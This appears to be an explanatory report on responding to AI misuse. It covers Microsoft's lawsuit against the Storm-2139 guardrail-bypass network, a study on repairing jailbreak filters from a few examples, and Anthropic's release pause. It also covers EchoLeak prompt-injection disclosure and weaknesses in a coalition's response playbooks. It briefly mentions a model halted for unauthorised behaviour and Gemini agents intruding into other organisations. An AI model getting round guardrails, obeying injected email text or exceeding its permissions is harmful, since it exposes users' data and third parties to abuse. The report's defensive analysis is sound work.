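Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit has also responded to guardrail bypasses by suing ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, according to Security Affairs. Microsoft later named members of a network it calls Storm-2139.

Claims Journal (2025) reports that hackers collected customers' logins from public sources and used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI. They changed what the services could do, then sold access to others with instructions for making harmful content, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft named people in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam, but did not name two others in Florida and Illinois.

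As with a malware bypass, Microsoft and its customers faced two incidents at once. Customers' logins had been stolen, and outsiders could get round Microsoft's guardrails. Changing the logins would shut the group out of those accounts, but its bypass tools would still work elsewhere. If Microsoft only strengthened the guardrails, the group could still use the accounts and run up bills.

A lawsuit fixes neither problem, but it can raise the cost of running a business that sells bypasses. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* reports that the company's amended complaint named the main developers of the tools, which makes more sense than pursuing users one at a time. Courts work slowly, though, and a judgment in Virginia may have little effect on a defendant in Iran.

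An antivirus vendor could try the same approach but would usually have less evidence, because attackers can test their files without contacting the vendor. The provider of a hosted model has account records and a contract that forbids the conduct. It should keep those records in a form a court will accept, even if its first priority is to block the account.

### Repairing a filter from a few examples

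In 2024, defences against jailbreaks often failed within hours of release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that providers repair their filters quickly after seeing a few successful jailbreaks, instead of trying to block every one in advance.

The researchers tested the idea on three language models of the time, including GPT-4o, each protected by a filter that read the user's request first. They gave the defence a few successful examples of each of six known jailbreak methods. Another language model then wrote about 1,000 variations per method, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers built five competing defences from these variations and harmless requests.

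Retraining the filter worked best. Retrained on one example of each attack method, the filter cut the success rate of new attacks using those methods by 99.6%, and that of altered versions it had not seen by 93.6%. Automatically written pattern rules also worked well against the original methods but much less well against the altered ones, as one would expect from the narrow rules used to contain a malware bypass.

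Most of the benefit came from the variations. When the researchers retrained the filter only on the original examples, attacks of both kinds still succeeded about 12% of the time. With the full set of variations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variations also helped the retrained filter, though less consistently, and did little for the other defences.

These results are much better than those from retraining malware detectors on captured samples, and the method is worth copying. But Peng and colleagues prepared the altered attacks themselves, and nobody studied the repaired filter and then tried to get round it, so this was not an adaptive retest. They acknowledge that attackers who know how the repair works may find new strategies, and the hardened Android detectors did fail against manipulations left out of their training.

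The test of harmless requests was also somewhat favourable to the retrained filter. The researchers made the comparison fairer by setting the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged, but its harmless training data came from WildChat, the same collection of ChatGPT conversations used to measure refusals. Peng and colleagues concede that this probably explains part of the result. A provider should measure refusals on conversations from other sources, particularly from doctors, security staff and others whose legitimate questions resemble misuse.

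Even a rate of 1.3% leaves room for persistence. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a good chance of at least one success:

1 − (1 − 0.013)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 73%

If the provider suspended an account after five failed attempts, the attacker's chance of success would drop to about 6% per account. A filter repair and account limits therefore work better together, although an attacker can open more accounts.

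The approach also assumes that the provider can recognise a jailbroken answer after failing to block it. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid repair suits misuse in which each failure does limited harm, because the provider can learn from early cases. Repairing the filter the next day is too late if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster.

### Holding back the next model

Two years later, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, still did not consider its misuse classifiers good enough for its next models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out steps his company has taken to slow the development of frontier models, the most capable ones. One was to pause their general release until the classifiers improve. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces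 six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

This release pause is separate from the six-week delay in the headlines, in which Anthropic moved the start of training for a future model from November to January to improve security and alignment. The pause applies to finished models and the filters around them, so it more closely resembles a vendor withholding a product because its defence has failed a test.

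The parallel with antivirus software is incomplete because holding back a release has opposite effects. An antivirus vendor that holds back a new detector leaves customers with the old blind spot, whereas a chatbot provider that holds back a more capable model keeps attackers from using its new abilities through the public service. Pausing the release is therefore reasonable when the filter cannot yet handle serious misuse, especially since rapid repair is least suitable for such misuse.

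Anthropic's pause does not protect the models already on sale. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its top-of-the-range Mythos and Fable. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dates the latest of those updates to 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The post also objects that outsiders cannot verify the training delay and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is sufficient.

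That objection also applies to the release pause. In the passage announcing it, Amodei doesn't say what bypass rate, false positive limit or amount of adaptive testing would end it. Limits set in advance, as for a repaired malware model, would make the pause easier to judge. Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR, what it calls "employee-like access", so they could check whether the limits had been met without publishing details that help attackers.

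OpenAI made a similar decision for a different reason. On 28 September 2026 it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The risk comes from what the model does without a malicious user, so a better misuse filter would not necessarily solve the problem.

### Disclosing

The disclosure of EchoLeak followed the usual order for a software flaw. Aim Security reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed the full fix in May, and both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that attackers had used it. Reddy and Gujral credit this coordination with preventing harm, which is plausible. But the attack left few traces for customers, so their safety depended heavily on how thoroughly Microsoft searched its own records.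 The repair also took about four months, during which someone else could have found the same method.

EchoLeak received a CVE identifier even though customers had nothing to install. They could still use the entry to check when they had been exposed and to ask Microsoft whether anyone had attacked them. This weakens one objection to giving model evasions CVE identifiers, that customers can do nothing with the entries.

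*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). Both scores are far above the Proofpoint filter's. They reflect the data that Copilot could reach, not how often the classifier missed a hostile email. This is a sensible way to rate an injection, so the same weakness deserves a higher rating after a customer connects the assistant to more files.

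Customers need different information from the provider of an AI assistant than from an antivirus vendor. A version number is of little use if the provider updates everyone at once. The provider's notice should say when customers were exposed, which connected services the attack could reach, whether the provider has searched its logs for victims, and which credentials customers should replace.

If an agent has broken into another organisation, that organisation needs to know immediately so that it can change any passwords the agent guessed, even if public disclosure has to wait. According to KTVU, Google did not disclose Gemini's intrusions from May until September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

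Publishing a working jailbreak is risky because the text is often the entire attack, and anyone can paste it into a chatbot. Microsoft left the prompts and images out of its court filings against Storm-2139 to limit their spread. Someone who finds a jailbreak in a hosted model can wait for a fix and then publish more. If the model is downloadable, the finder should keep the working text private, because old copies stay vulnerable.

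### How far the Coalition's framework helps

Experts outside the response teams also see a need for better instructions. *AI Security Priorities* ranks incident response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness, with input from more than 20 industry leaders, officials and specialists. The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is one of the most detailed so far. It covers roles, evidence, containment and regulatory reporting, and includes sample playbooks that software can partly carry out.

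The framework is less useful for evasion than its list of incident types suggests. The Coalition includes "Adversarial Evasion" but puts it under performance and robustness failures, next to drift, while poisoning and model theft appear under security vulnerabilities. A company that assigned incidents by these headings could send an attack to its data scientists as a quality problem. The Coalition also gives evasion as an example of a playbook that organisations should have, but explains it as "Prompt/Content Bypass", which seems to refer to getting past a language model's filters.

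None of the six sample playbooks is devoted to evasion. Four concern language models, agents or the documents that language models retrieve. The other two cover poisoned training data and the abuse of cloud credentials. The response plan applies only to language models, agents and systems that retrieve documents for language models. An antivirus vendor could use the advice on roles and evidence, but it would have to write its own steps for replaying a file, measuring a bypass rate and testing a new threshold. The suggested log fields include a confidence score and the model version but not the file's features or the threshold in use.

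The sample playbook for prompt injection ends if its first scan finds nothing, so even for prompt injection it has no steps for attacks the scan misses. The scan checks users' text, retrieved documents and the agent's settings for known hostile patterns. If it finds any, the playbook suspends the session, filters the document or takes the agent offline, depending on where the text came from. It then alerts the security team and records the incident.

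Responders would probably exit the playbook at that point in an attack like EchoLeak, because its email was designed to look like ordinary business correspondence. The playbook needs another trigger, such as a user's report, an unexpected tool call or data arriving where it should not. It also lacks steps for revoking credentials and reconstructing what the agent did, although the framework elsewhere recommends replacing keys and preserving tool logs.

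Teams can find such gaps before an attacker does. The Coalition recommends discussion exercises every quarter, and one of them could begin with an injection that the scanner has already missed. The team would have to detect the injection from its effects, stop the agent, decide which credentials to replace and contact the provider.
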